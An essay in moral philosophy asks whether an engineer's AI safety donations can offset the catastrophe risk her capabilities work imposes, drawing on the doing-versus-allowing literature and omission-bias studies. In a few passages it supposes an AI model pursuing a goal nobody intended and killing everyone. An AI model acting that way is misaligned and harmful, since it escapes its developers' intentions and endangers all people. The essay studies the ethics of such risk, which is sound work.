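# Doing versus allowing harm, and whether donations to AI safety can cancel the AI risk a person imposes

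## The question and the terms it needs

Moral offsetting is the practice of pairing a harmful or risky act with a beneficial one so that the two together are permissible. A familiar example is carbon offsetting, in which a traveller takes a flight and pays someone to plant trees. The stakes are higher for some people who work on artificial intelligence and think it could cause a catastrophe. Their work brings more powerful AI closer, and they donate money to make it safer. Whether their donations can cancel the risk depends partly on whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which moral philosophers have long disputed.

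Suppose an engineer at an AI company does work that raises the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 1 in 100 million. Multiplying the deaths by the added probability gives 80 expected deaths. She also donates to AI safety, and her donations lower the same probability by 1.5 in 100 million, which averts 120 expected deaths. These numbers are stipulated for the example and are not estimates of any real engineer's effect. Is it morally permissible for her to do both?

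Eighty expected deaths is not a forecast that 80 people will die. In almost every way the future could go, her work costs nobody anything, and in the tiny remainder it costs everyone their lives. She has four options:

| What she does | Change in the probability of catastrophe | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | 0 |
| Only the work | +1 in 100 million | +80 |
| Only the donations | −1.5 in 100 million | −120 |
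| Both | −0.5 in 100 million | −40 |

Doing the work and donating leads to 40 fewer expected deaths than doing neither, but 80 more than donating and finding other work. Much of the disagreement about offsetting is about which of these comparisons matters.

Her work accelerates capabilities. Accelerating capabilities means contributing work or money that makes AI systems more powerful sooner than they would otherwise have been. Inventing a better training method would count, and so would investing in a company that trains large models. A safety donation is money for research, policy or defences meant to lower the chance that AI causes serious harm. It might pay for tests that catch dangerous behaviour in a model before its release.

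In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. GDN Online reported that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low; the worry is about systems that may soon improve themselves. These are personal judgments, not measurements, but someone who shares them and keeps building AI cannot claim to be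 unaware of the risk.

### Doing harm, allowing harm and constraints

A person does harm by bringing it about, and allows harm by failing to prevent harm that comes from elsewhere. For example, someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water kills the swimmer, while someone who jogs past a drowning stranger lets the stranger drown. Both could have prevented a death, so the ability to prevent it doesn't distinguish them. Failing to act can also be a cause, as when houseplants die because their owner doesn't water them, so it isn't quite right to say that only the killer causes a death.

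*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Frances Howard-Snyder and later editors, separates the distinction between doing and allowing harm from several others that often accompany it. One is whether the harm was intended. A driver who fatally runs someone over without noticing has still killed them. Another, more relevant to the engineer, is whether the harm was certain. Suppose a poisoner slips small doses into a victim's meals, with a 20 percent chance that the poison will fail, and the victim dies. The poisoner has killed the victim even though the death wasn't certain. So the low probability in the engineer's case, 1 in 100 million, does not by itself mean that she merely allows harm.

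Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction has any moral weight. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think it has none. James Rachels argued for the same conclusion with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches. Smith seems no worse than Jones. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when unjustified. The police may enter a home for reasons that would not justify a neighbour in doing so, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. In the same way, an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die could be equally bad, even if killing needs a much stronger justification.

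A constraint is a moral rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would have somewhat better results. Most people think it wrong to steal a rich stranger's wallet, even if giving the money to charity would do more good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the word for restrictions that do not come from a special relationship, such as a parent's to a child. They also note that some believers in constraints treat certain ones as absolute, while others think they can give way, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. That exception currently does little to justify the engineer's work, because her donations make a catastrophe only very slightly less likely and she could make them without doing the work.

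### Risk and prospects

The engineer will most probably never harm anyone, but she certainly imposes a risk, which means acting in a way that raises the probability that someone else comes to harm. Firing a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if the bullet hits nobody. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity use that example in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* to argue that the relevant probabilities are those supported by the evidence that one can reasonably require the agent to have. An all-knowing ballistics expert might have seen that the bullet would miss, but the shooter had no such knowledge.

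Barry and Cullity measure risk by its effect on people's prospects. A person's prospect consists of the outcomes that person may face, how much harm each involves, and how probable each is. Suppose a bag holds a numbered ball for each of a hundred people, and the person whose ball is drawn will suffer some harm. Just before the draw, someone shakes the bag. The shaking will very probably change who suffers, but each person's chance remains 1 in 100. On their account, the shaker has imposed no risk, because nobody's prospect is worse.

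This way of counting favours the engineer. The catastrophe in the example kills everyone, so her work endangers the same people her donations protect. Her work raises each person's chance of dying in it by 1 in 100 million and her donations lower that chance by 1.5 in 100 million, so everyone is slightly safer than if she had done neither. This does not settle whether people might still have a right against the risk her work adds.

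### What counts as offsetting

*Moral offsetting* (Foerster 2019) gives the most careful definition of offsetting. A good act offsets the wrongness of a bad act if and only if doing the bad act alone is wrong but doing both is permissible. The paper defines a parallel notion for blame. Its lead example is Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he thinks the gift prevents as much harm to animals as his diet causes.

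Taken alone, the definition lets in too much, so Foerster adds three conditions.

- The bad act must still be harmful when done together with the good one. Leaving a child at soccer practice and never coming back would be wrong, and leaving her there and collecting her later is fine, but no one would say that the second trip makes up for a harm. There was no harm.
- It must be possible to do the good act without the bad one. If the only way to reach five people in danger is to step on the foot of a man who blocks the path, the rescue justifies the step, but as a necessary part of the rescue.
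- The agent must do the good act for the sake of offsetting the bad one.

The engineer donates to make up for her work, and the example assumes that she could give the same sums from savings or from a job elsewhere. The condition about harm uses Foerster's comparative definition, by which an event harms someone if it makes things go worse for that person overall than they would have gone without it. Suppose the engineer would donate nothing if she did not do the work. Then everyone would face a slightly higher risk without her work, so it would not count as bad for anyone. A sensible comparison has to hold the donations fixed. Her work then raises everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 100 million, compared with what it would be if she donated the same sums and worked elsewhere. Even then, she has probably imposed only a risk, not a harm. Foerster offers a looser condition that would cover her,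 which requires only that the bad act breach a duty with some weight, even if other considerations can outweigh that duty.

Other philosophers use "offsetting" for the attempt, which can fail. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson say that a person offsets a harmful act by performing a separate act that does at least as much good as the first does harm, with the intention of making the harmful act permissible. This report uses Foerster's sense, in which a donation has not offset the work if the work is still wrong.

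### Two arguments

The case for the engineer rests on the net result of what she does:

N1. Her work and her donations together leave the world no worse, in expectation, than if she had done neither.

N2. It would be permissible for her to do neither.

N3. If doing neither of two things is permissible, and doing both leaves the world no worse in expectation, then doing both is permissible.

N4. So it is permissible for her to do both.

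The model for this question comes from climate ethics, where the philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that people who fully offset their emissions add nothing to the atmosphere on balance, and so do no harm or injustice by emitting. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, splits a stronger version of this reasoning into two premises. The empirical premise is that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting. The normative premise is that, with emissions, the net result is what matters. Baras rejects both. The empirical premise can fail because a wind farm might have been built without the offsetter's money, or because loggers kept out of one forest may move to another.

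Similar doubts apply to safety donations. For example, a grant may only replace money that another funder would have given. The engineer's stipulated figures rule out such problems, so N1 is true in her case. For actual AI employees who would donate to offset their work, N1 is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

A strict consequentialist has to deny N2, even though it looks harmless. If morality requires the best available option, the engineer must donate and must not do the work, so doing both is wrong and so is doing neither. The argument therefore depends on the ordinary view that people need not do all the good they can, even though it sounds consequentialist.

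That leaves N3, on which the argument depends most. N3 uses a comparison with doing neither act, which the literature calls the Standard Baseline. This is the prospect of harm that a population would face if the agent performed none of the acts in question. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees with Barry and Cullity that a permissible set of acts must not impose excessive risk relative to this baseline. But they treat this as a necessary condition, while N3 treats it as sufficient. It doesn't seem sufficient in the case of an arsonist who burns a house with a family inside and pays for fire safety that prevents at least as many deaths elsewhere. The world is no worse for the pair of acts, yet it still seems plain that he acts wrongly. There is a different doubt about N3 in the case of a boater who pollutes a river but stops someone else from polluting, where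 doing neither may not be the right baseline.

The case against the engineer runs through the difference between doing and allowing:

C1. By accelerating capabilities she does harm, or imposes a risk of doing it.

C2. By donating she gives aid, helping to prevent harm that she would otherwise only allow.

C3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to prevent the same amount of harm by giving aid.

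C4. If so, aid that equals the harm, or somewhat exceeds it, does not cancel it.

C5. So her donations do not make her work permissible.

Both arguments assume that the work would be wrong without the donations, since otherwise there would be nothing to offset. Their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of their premises must be false.

The case of an engineer who speeds up a dangerous AI system bears on C1. That premise is less obvious than it looks, because her contribution would reach any victims through colleagues, rival companies and the behaviour of an AI system. The polluted river case bears on both C2 and N3. A boater who removes as much toxin as the boat added seems to be cleaning up rather than giving aid, and a donation that removed the very danger the engineer's work added might also count as cleaning up.

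Philippa Foot and Quinn both defended C3 by appeal to rights. They argued that people have negative rights against interference and positive rights to assistance, and that it generally takes more to override a negative right. Quinn's reason was that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not why those should be the negative rights. Foot's rescue cases, in which a driver can reach five people only by running over one, are the usual test of C3.

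The engineer's numbers start to matter with C4. Foerster points out that a believer in offsetting can accept C3 but demand a stronger reason for the good act, perhaps one as strong as the reason against the bad act, or even two or three times as strong. The engineer adds 80 expected deaths and averts 120, or 1.5 for each one she adds. If an expected death that she causes counts for twice as much as one that she averts, she needs to avert 160 and falls 40 short. A larger donation would then be enough. But C4 covers only aid that "somewhat exceeds" the harm, so it leaves open whether moral reasons combine like weights on a scale, in which case some sum would always be enough.

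The billions of people who did not agree to the risk are relevant to both C1 and N3. The engineer's work and donations together give each of them better prospects than if she had done neither. If any of them still has a complaint against her, it must be about the work considered alone or about her deciding on their behalf.

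## Running over one person to save five

Philosophers usually test premise C3, that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to give aid, on two rescues that Philippa Foot describes in *Killing and Letting Die*. In Rescue I, a driver is hurrying by jeep to reach five people before the tide drowns them. The driver hears of another person who needs rescuing from a different disaster, but there is no time for both, so the driver leaves that person to die. In Rescue II, the driver is again on the way to the five, but the road is narrow and rocky and a man is stuck on it. He is in no danger except from the jeep. If the driver stops, the man will be all right and the five will drown.

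In both cases the choice is between one death and five, yet most people think the driver may carry on in Rescue I and must stop in Rescue II. The driver's intentions don't explain this, since the driver in Rescue II doesn't want to kill anyone and would be glad if the man got free. Foot makes the same point with a case in which a factory could make a substance that would save many lives, but the process would give off fumes that kill one person. It would be wrong to go ahead, even though the poisoning would be only a side effect.

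Foot's explanation is that the driver in Rescue II would start the sequence of events that kills the man, while the driver in Rescue I lets a sequence that began elsewhere continue. Starting such a sequence usually violates a right against interference, but letting one continue violates at most a right to aid, which is more easily overridden. The lone person in Rescue I may have some claim to the driver's help, but five others need the jeep too.

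Foot allows that people may sometimes redirect a danger that already exists. If a runaway tram is heading for five people, it seems right to switch it onto a track with one person on it. People may also divert a flood towards an area where fewer would drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. This exception doesn't cover the engineer's work, because it raises the risk for everybody rather than steering an existing danger away from anyone.

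### Whose body is it?

Foot's account doesn't explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. Quinn argued in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) that people would otherwise have no real say over their own bodies. He thought it incoherent to rank rights to aid higher, so the remaining alternative is that the two kinds of right are equally strong.

On that alternative, nobody may kill the man on the road when his loss would be greater than the gain to others. But Quinn, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the balance of losses and gains would fully explain this protection, and the man's own say would add nothing to it. On Quinn's view, something belongs to a person only if that person's say over it can override the greater needs of others.

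Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument doesn't single out rights against interference. Rights over the upper half of the body could take priority over rights over the lower half. That would be absurd, but the argument doesn't explain why.

Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she distinguishes two ways one person can impose on another. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on the pedestrian causally. But if morality requires a driver to swerve into a falling tree to keep it from hitting a pedestrian, the pedestrian's need places demands on the driver's body and car, which Woollard calls normative imposition.

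*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015), a review of Woollard's book, explains how the argument continues. A car isn't really mine if other people may take it apart whenever that would do more good, or if I have to check every morning whether anyone needs it more than I do. Likewise, for a body to belong to someone, others must generally not interfere with it, and its owner must generally be free not to use it for their benefit. So morality has to include both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow some harm. Giving priority to the upper half of the body would secure neither the constraint nor the permission.

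The permission has limits. Woollard thinks people must make large sacrifices in rare emergencies that involve them personally, such as a child drowning in front of them, and must also contribute regularly to ongoing needs. She thinks most people in wealthy countries give far too little.

The engineer's case can be made into a pair like Foot's. Suppose a neighbour with a harmless job could afford to donate as much as she does but gives only a third of that. The neighbour averts 40 expected deaths. The engineer averts 120 and adds 80, so on balance she also averts 40. Each could have averted 120 and falls short by 80, the neighbour by keeping money and the engineer by adding to the danger. If Woollard is right, these shortfalls are morally different, because the neighbour's money belongs at least mostly to the neighbour, while the lives that the engineer's work endangers do not belong to the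 engineer.

### Rachels, Kagan and Bennett

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, compared two cases that differ only in whether a man kills or lets die. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones only watches his cousin drown, though he is ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary. Both men are motivated by an inheritance. If letting die were in itself less bad than killing, Jones's plea that he only let the boy die should have some weight, but it has none. Rachels concluded that killings usually seem worse because of other things that go with them, such as the killer's motives.

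Quinn's reply, that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind is harder to justify, weakens this argument. Foot adds that Jones had a strong duty to save the boy, out of charity and because adults owe children special care, and nothing counted against saving him. So Jones violated a duty to aid, Smith violated a duty not to interfere, and the two violations may well be equally bad. The difference between the duties appears only when something overrides the duty to aid but not the duty not to interfere, as the needs of the five do in the rescues.

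Other replies deny that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. This is a clever test, but intuitions about killing people to resurrect children are weak evidence. Foot's reply is better because it can accept Rachels's judgment about the bathtub case and still explain the rescue cases.

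Shelly Kagan objects to Rachels's inference from one matched pair that the distinction never matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan argues that this inference assumes each factor adds a fixed amount to an act's moral status, whatever else is present. But factors may combine in other ways, such as by multiplying, and a factor that doubles the weight of another consideration makes no difference when that consideration has no weight. And if one matched pair were enough, Rescue I and Rescue II would show that the distinction does matter, so the method would lead to a contradiction.

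This objection helps against Rachels, but Kagan himself opposes the distinction, and the objection also applies to Foot's rescues. They don't show on their own that doing harm is harder to justify in every case. Foot never claimed that it was, and a defender can reply that the rescues only have to show that the distinction matters sometimes. Quinn's and Woollard's arguments then have to show where else it matters. So in the engineer's case, it isn't enough to cite Rescue II and say that adding risk is also a kind of doing. One has to ask whether her work takes from people something that is theirs to control.

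Jonathan Bennett's attack is more fundamental, because it begins with an account of what the distinction is. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) imagines a vehicle on a slope that ends at a cliff. If John pushes it over, only a tiny share of the ways he could have moved at that moment would have led to its destruction. If it is already rolling and he fails to put a rock in its path, nearly all of them would have. For Bennett that is the clear, objective difference between the two cases. It has no moral weight, since nobody is less to blame for a disaster just because most of the alternatives would have ended the same way. Bennett then argues that where the distinction between killing and letting die differs from this one, the difference doesn't make letting die any better.

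One reply is that Bennett has identified the wrong distinction. He describes Henry, who sits in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If Henry keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle and close a circuit. Suppose this sets off an explosion that kills a man called Bill. Since almost any movement would save Bill, Bennett's test groups Henry's stillness with pushing the vehicle. Quinn compares this with a case in which any movement would trip a motion detector and blow Bill up. It seems permissible for Henry to keep still in the first case if that is the only way to save five other people, but impermissible for him to move in the second case for the same purpose. People's judgments therefore follow some distinction other than Bennett's, and the fact that his doesn't matter morally is no evidence against theirs.

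Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, replies that the distinction has some weight even on Bennett's analysis. People have a duty to stay alert to the harm their conduct may cause, but nobody could check every consequence of every act. Suppose a runner would knock an unbraked car off a cliff by running past it. Whether the car goes over depends on whether the runner takes that path, so the harm is closely tied to the plan and easy to notice. Harm that a person would merely allow usually has no such tie to their plans. So someone who does harm as a side effect has normally been careless in a way that someone who allows it has not. Woollard admits that this defence is modest, and it has little force against the engineer, who has noticed the risk and donates because of it.

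The writer Joe Carlsmith raises a more troubling objection in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* In his example, Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital in time. In one version she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die without her help. In the other he is healthy but stuck on a bridge, and she can get across only by running him over. If the distinction holds, Maria may save herself in the first version but must die in the second. But Wilfred would lose his life either way, and he has no reason to prefer one death to the other. It seems strange, then, that Maria must die for him because of a difference that doesn't matter to him.

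Quinn and Woollard could answer that Wilfred does have reason to care about what other people are permitted to do to him. If they are permitted to kill him whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he has less control over his life even if nobody ever does it. I think this is the best reply, but it seems to rest partly on the advantages of living under a rule, and Carlsmith's objection does not apply to justifications of that kind. Such a justification could also help the engineer, because people might live better under a rule that let anyone add a little danger so long as they removed more than they added.

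### Experiments on omission bias

Some psychologists suspect that the intuition behind C3 is a bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave people stories in which someone could choose to act or not to act, with the same intentions, motives and consequences either way. People often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act. These ratings tended to go with a belief that omissions do not cause outcomes.

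Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated one of these experiments with 313 participants in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), after registering their plan in advance. Participants who read about harm through action rated it as more immoral, and the person as more responsible, than those who read about harm through omission. The smallest of these effects was 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average participant in the action group gave a harsher rating than about two-thirds of the omission group.

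So the tendency is real and fairly large. The experiments alone can't settle whether it is an error, because calling it a bias assumes that the distinction has no moral weight. But they do give some grounds for suspicion. Omissions can be causes, as the unwatered houseplants show, so people who excuse an omission because it "caused nothing" are making a mistake. And when the person who fails to act has the same bad motive as the person who acts, the case resembles Smith and Jones, where Foot and Quinn would not expect one to be much worse than the other. People may be applying a sound distinction to cases it doesn't fit.

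A different experiment poses a more direct threat. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the plans were described as saving 200 for certain or having a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group was offered the same plans, described as 400 dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22 percent chose the certain option. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and a change of wording can turn one into the other. Perhaps they object to Rescue II because they see the death of the man on the road as a loss and the rescue of the five as a gain.

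Kamm replies with a version of the case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote, because poisonous snakes will reach the town within hours and kill everyone without protection. One healthy person blocks the road. All six are well now, so each death would be a loss, but it still seems wrong to run over the one. The framing effect therefore can't be the whole explanation.

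Still, such results are a reason to trust some intuitions more than others. The philosopher Camilla Colombo suggests that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb that works well in standard cases and less well in unusual ones. Rescue II is fairly standard, since it involves one vehicle and one victim. The engineer's case is very unusual, since it involves a rise of 1 in 100 million in the chance that everybody dies, so a gut reaction to it, favourable or not, is weak evidence.

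### When a constraint gives way

Even if C3 survives these attacks, it doesn't follow that doing harm is always wrong. Foot mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. The owner has a right that others leave the house alone, but the need to stop the fire overrides it. Destroying the house is permissible because enough is at stake (the fire threatens far more than one house) and the harm is necessary (nothing else would stop the fire). If a hose would work just as well, the size of the fire wouldn't justify destroying the house.

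There is no agreed figure for how many lives must be saved to justify killing one person. Foot notes that some people think nothing could justify torture or the deliberate killing of the innocent. Those who accept a threshold usually put it well above five lives for one, because a threshold of five or lower would make Rescue II permissible. The engineer averts 120 expected deaths and adds 80, or 1.5 averted for each one added. If five to one isn't enough, 1.5 to 1 seems far too low.

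She could object that this comparison is unfair because the driver in Rescue II would kill a particular man for certain, while she raises each person's chance of dying by a tiny amount. An ambulance that speeds to a patient adds a small risk for every pedestrian it passes, and most people accept that without asking for five lives saved per expected death. It seems to me that the threshold is much lower for small risks spread over many people. If so, the ratio of 1.5 to 1 doesn't settle the matter against her.

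Counting human extinction as far worse than 8 billion separate deaths doesn't help her case, because her work adds to the chance of the same catastrophe that her donations make less likely. Extinction may be far worse, since it would also prevent all future generations from existing. But if it counts for ten times as much, the figures become 1,200 and 800, and the ratio is still 1.5 to 1.

Necessity is a much bigger problem for her. If Rescue II had a second road that reached the beach just as fast and had nobody on it, the driver would have to take that road, whether 5 people or 5,000 were waiting there. Saving them is a reason to drive to the beach but not to run over the man, because running him over wouldn't help save anyone.

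The engineer could make the same donations without doing the risky work, from savings or from a job elsewhere, and they would avert the same 120 expected deaths. The risky work itself would then avert no deaths and add 80 expected deaths. The ratio that bears on whether she may do the work is therefore 0 to 80 rather than 1.5 to 1.

A larger donation doesn't change this. Suppose her donations averted 12,000 expected deaths, or 150 for each one her work adds. That would pass almost anyone's threshold, but she could still avert all 12,000 without doing the work. Now suppose another engineer can develop a safety test only by building a more capable model. Building the model adds 80 expected deaths, and the test averts 120. The ratio is back to 1.5 to 1, but nobody can have the benefit without the risk. That engineer has a case, though its strength depends on where the threshold lies. So the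 donor's ability to donate without doing the work weakens her case more than her modest ratio does.

The dangerous work doesn't become necessary just because she would never donate except to make up for it. She could still donate without doing the work, just as a driver who refuses to take the empty road could still take it. It would be different if the money could come only from the dangerous work. That may be true for some AI employees, but the example rules it out.

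She might also say that changing jobs would be a great sacrifice. Avoiding a great sacrifice can excuse a failure to help, as when someone lets a child drown because attempting a rescue would be fatal to the rescuer. But on Woollard's view, as Blair explains it, avoiding the same sacrifice may not justify doing the same harm. Nobody may push a child into a pond to save their own life. Small risks are again easier to justify, since people may drive to picnics even though this endangers others for very little benefit. If the engineer's work were like that, though, it would be permissible without any donation, and there would be nothing to offset.

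In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2024) mentions critics who want philosophers to spend less time on cases like these and more time making sure people in real life have other options. The engineer already has another option, and if her work counts as doing harm, neither exception permits it.

Her problem doesn't depend on her numbers, either. On Foerster's definition, a good act can offset a bad one only if the agent could have done the good act without the bad one. The necessity exception applies only when the good act required the bad one, so no case of offsetting can qualify for it, however large the donation. A defender of offsetting needs some other reason why a good act should count in favour of a harm it did not require.

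## An engineer who speeds up a dangerous AI system

Premise C1 is that the engineer does harm, or imposes a risk of doing it, by accelerating capabilities. To test it, suppose she develops a training method that makes her company's next model more capable and ready two months sooner. Her colleagues train the model and executives release it. The model then pursues a goal that nobody intended, and everyone dies. The 1 in 100 million figure is the chance that this happens and would not have happened without her method. If it does, has she killed people, enabled something else to kill them, or merely let them die?

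Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. The tests give the same result for someone who pushes a boulder onto a hiker, but they sometimes give different results when more steps separate the act from the death. In the engineer's case, a great many steps would separate the work from any deaths.

### Five tests

Foot's test, as in the two rescues, is whether an agent starts the sequence of events that ends in harm or lets it continue. Keeping a sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped also counts as doing harm. Removing an obstacle to a sequence, which Foot calls enabling, counts as allowing harm. Speeding up a sequence that would have continued anyway does not clearly fit either category, and an AI engineer might describe her job this way.

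But if a cart is rolling slowly towards a man who has time to get clear, and someone shoves it so that it hits him before he can move, that person has surely done him harm. According to Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Foot describes people who keep a sequence going as starting a new stage of it. That description also fits the person who shoves the cart, and it fits the engineer in any future where the catastrophe happens because the model came too early.

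For Quinn, an agent does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. A rescue worker who drives past a trapped man allows harm, because the driving matters only as the reason nobody freed him. The engineer's job also keeps her from doing safety research, and that alone would be a failure to help. But her method contributes more directly, since it is part of what makes the model dangerous, so on Quinn's account she does harm. Bennett's test, which counts the ways an agent could have moved, gives the same verdict, because very few of the things she could have done at her desk would have produced the method.

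Kagan discusses a simpler test, though only to attack it. An agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test the engineer does no harm, because without her neither the new method nor her donations would exist, and everyone's chance of dying would be 0.5 in 100 million higher. But by the same reasoning, a king who stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking does no harm, because she too would be worse off without him. Woollard repairs the test by asking whether the particular harm would have occurred without the agent. The wound would not have occurred without the king, so he did harm. Likewise, the danger from the new method would not exist without the engineer. Her donations may help to justify her work, but the work still adds danger, just as the king still stabbed his wife even though he saved her life.

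Woollard's own account builds on Foot's. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm, and merely allows harm if the behaviour is a condition for the chain but not part of it. Facts about what happened (a car rolled down a hill) are substantial, while facts about what was missing (no rock lay in the car's path) usually aren't. There are exceptions for surprising absences, as when an actor spoils a play by not turning up, and for missing barriers that belonged to the victim.

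The engineer devised a method, the company trained a model with it, and the model killed people. The deaths depended on these events, but also on the absence of a finished defence that would have stopped the model. Blair raises this kind of difficulty with the case of a man who pushes a car down a slope. The car sets off a landslide, which sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car before it reached a cliff. Woollard answers by supposing that the rock had gone for some unrelated reason. The death would still depend on the push, so the man does harm. Now suppose that the defence would be ready in June whether or not the engineer did her work, and that her method brought the model forward from July to May. The defence is missing in May for reasons unrelated to her, and the deaths still depend on her method.

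Blair doubts that Woollard's answer works in every case. A stabbing, for example, is clearly doing harm, yet it kills by cutting off the flow of blood to the brain, which is also an absence. If Blair is right, Woollard's account is too lenient because it misses clear cases of doing harm, but the engineer counts as doing harm even on that account.

### Removing an obstacle

The engineer might instead say that she only removed a barrier, a hard technical problem that was holding back dangerous AI. In Jeff McMahan's main example of removing a barrier, a firefighter sets up a net for someone who has jumped from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch other people, the firefighter merely lets the jumper die. McMahan holds that removing a barrier merely allows harm only if the agent provided the barrier and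 it either isn't yet working or needs more from the agent to keep working. The engineer didn't provide the technical problem, so by this test removing it would still be doing harm.

On the usual reading of Foot, by contrast, anyone who removes an obstacle merely allows harm. The engineer's new description could then defeat C1, but that description isn't convincing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Rickless defends this reading of barrier cases but makes an exception for someone who opens the trapdoor of a gallows, because nothing threatened the man standing on it until then. The engineer's method likewise helped create the model, rather than removing a barrier that held back an existing one.

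Under McMahan's rule, a person who opens their own trapdoor may count as merely allowing the resulting death. An AI company that switched off its own safety filter could likewise claim that it merely allowed the harm that followed. That claim is hard to believe, which suggests that the rule works only when the danger doesn't come from the person or company that removes the protection.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, alongside doing and allowing harm. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) explains that, on their view, someone enables harm if something they did is relevant to it but no complete causal process connects the two. In simple cases, a complete process transfers or releases physical energy, as when someone pushes a cart into a man. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling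 harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

Woollard points out that an online bank transfer or a new law can be part of an intact sequence without fitting the physical picture of a flow of energy. The same seems true of software, so the engineer may not count as an enabler just because a flow of energy from a training method to a catastrophe is hard to trace.

Even if the engineer only enables harm, that might not reduce her responsibility much. In experiments that Barry, Lindauer and Øverland describe in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, people judged how much compensation an agent owed. They treated culpable enablers more like doers, and innocent enablers more like people who had merely allowed harm. The engineer knows about the risk, so people might treat her more like a doer.

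The same paper mentions a finding by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing harm when they think it morally bad. If only people who already disapprove of the engineer's work see it as doing harm, using C1 to support their disapproval would be circular. This is a good reason to rely on the tests more than on how the case strikes people.

### Colleagues, machines and crowds

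The engineer's method harms nobody until other people decide to use it. In Woollard's example, a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief steals the car and dies in a crash. She seems to have done harm, even though he chose to steal it. The colleagues' choices interrupt the link between the engineer's act and the harm less than the thief's choice does in Woollard's example, because the engineer expects her colleagues to use her method and is paid to help them do so.

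On Woollard's account, the decision to release the model is one more substantial fact in the chain, so it doesn't change the result. Other people's choices don't change the result on Quinn's or Bennett's test either, or on the repaired version of Kagan's. They also make no difference under McMahan's rule, which depends on who provided the barrier. They could matter on Foot's account, because a free decision might start a new sequence. If terrorists stole the model and built a weapon with it, it would be natural to say that they started the fatal sequence and that the engineer had at most made it possible. Saying this about a release that the company had planned all along is much less natural.

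The AI system's own behaviour also comes between the engineer and the victims. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard discusses driverless cars, where the immediate agent is a machine rather than a person, and argues that we can't assume that designing a machine to do harm matters morally in the same way as doing harm oneself. How the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies may depend on how we should understand the machine's behaviour, what kinds of machine people build, and what designers and owners expect. Some of the relevant conventions may not exist yet.

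If an AI system is only a complicated object, then its behavior is a step in the causal sequence that leads from the engineer's work to the harm, like the rolling of a boulder. Quinn thinks an object can even act on a person's behalf. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run on because he wants to reach some drowning people further along. Quinn says the passenger kills the person on the track. The engineer doesn't want the AI system to do what it does, so it isn't acting for her in that way. But Quinn's idea is needed in the passenger's case because the passenger did nothing. The engineer helped to build the system, so her case doesn't need it.

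If the AI system is instead an agent that makes choices, its choices also come between her work and the harm to the victims. That is a poor excuse for her, since she helped give the system the abilities it used. Few people would excuse the trainer of an attack dog just because the dog chose to bite.

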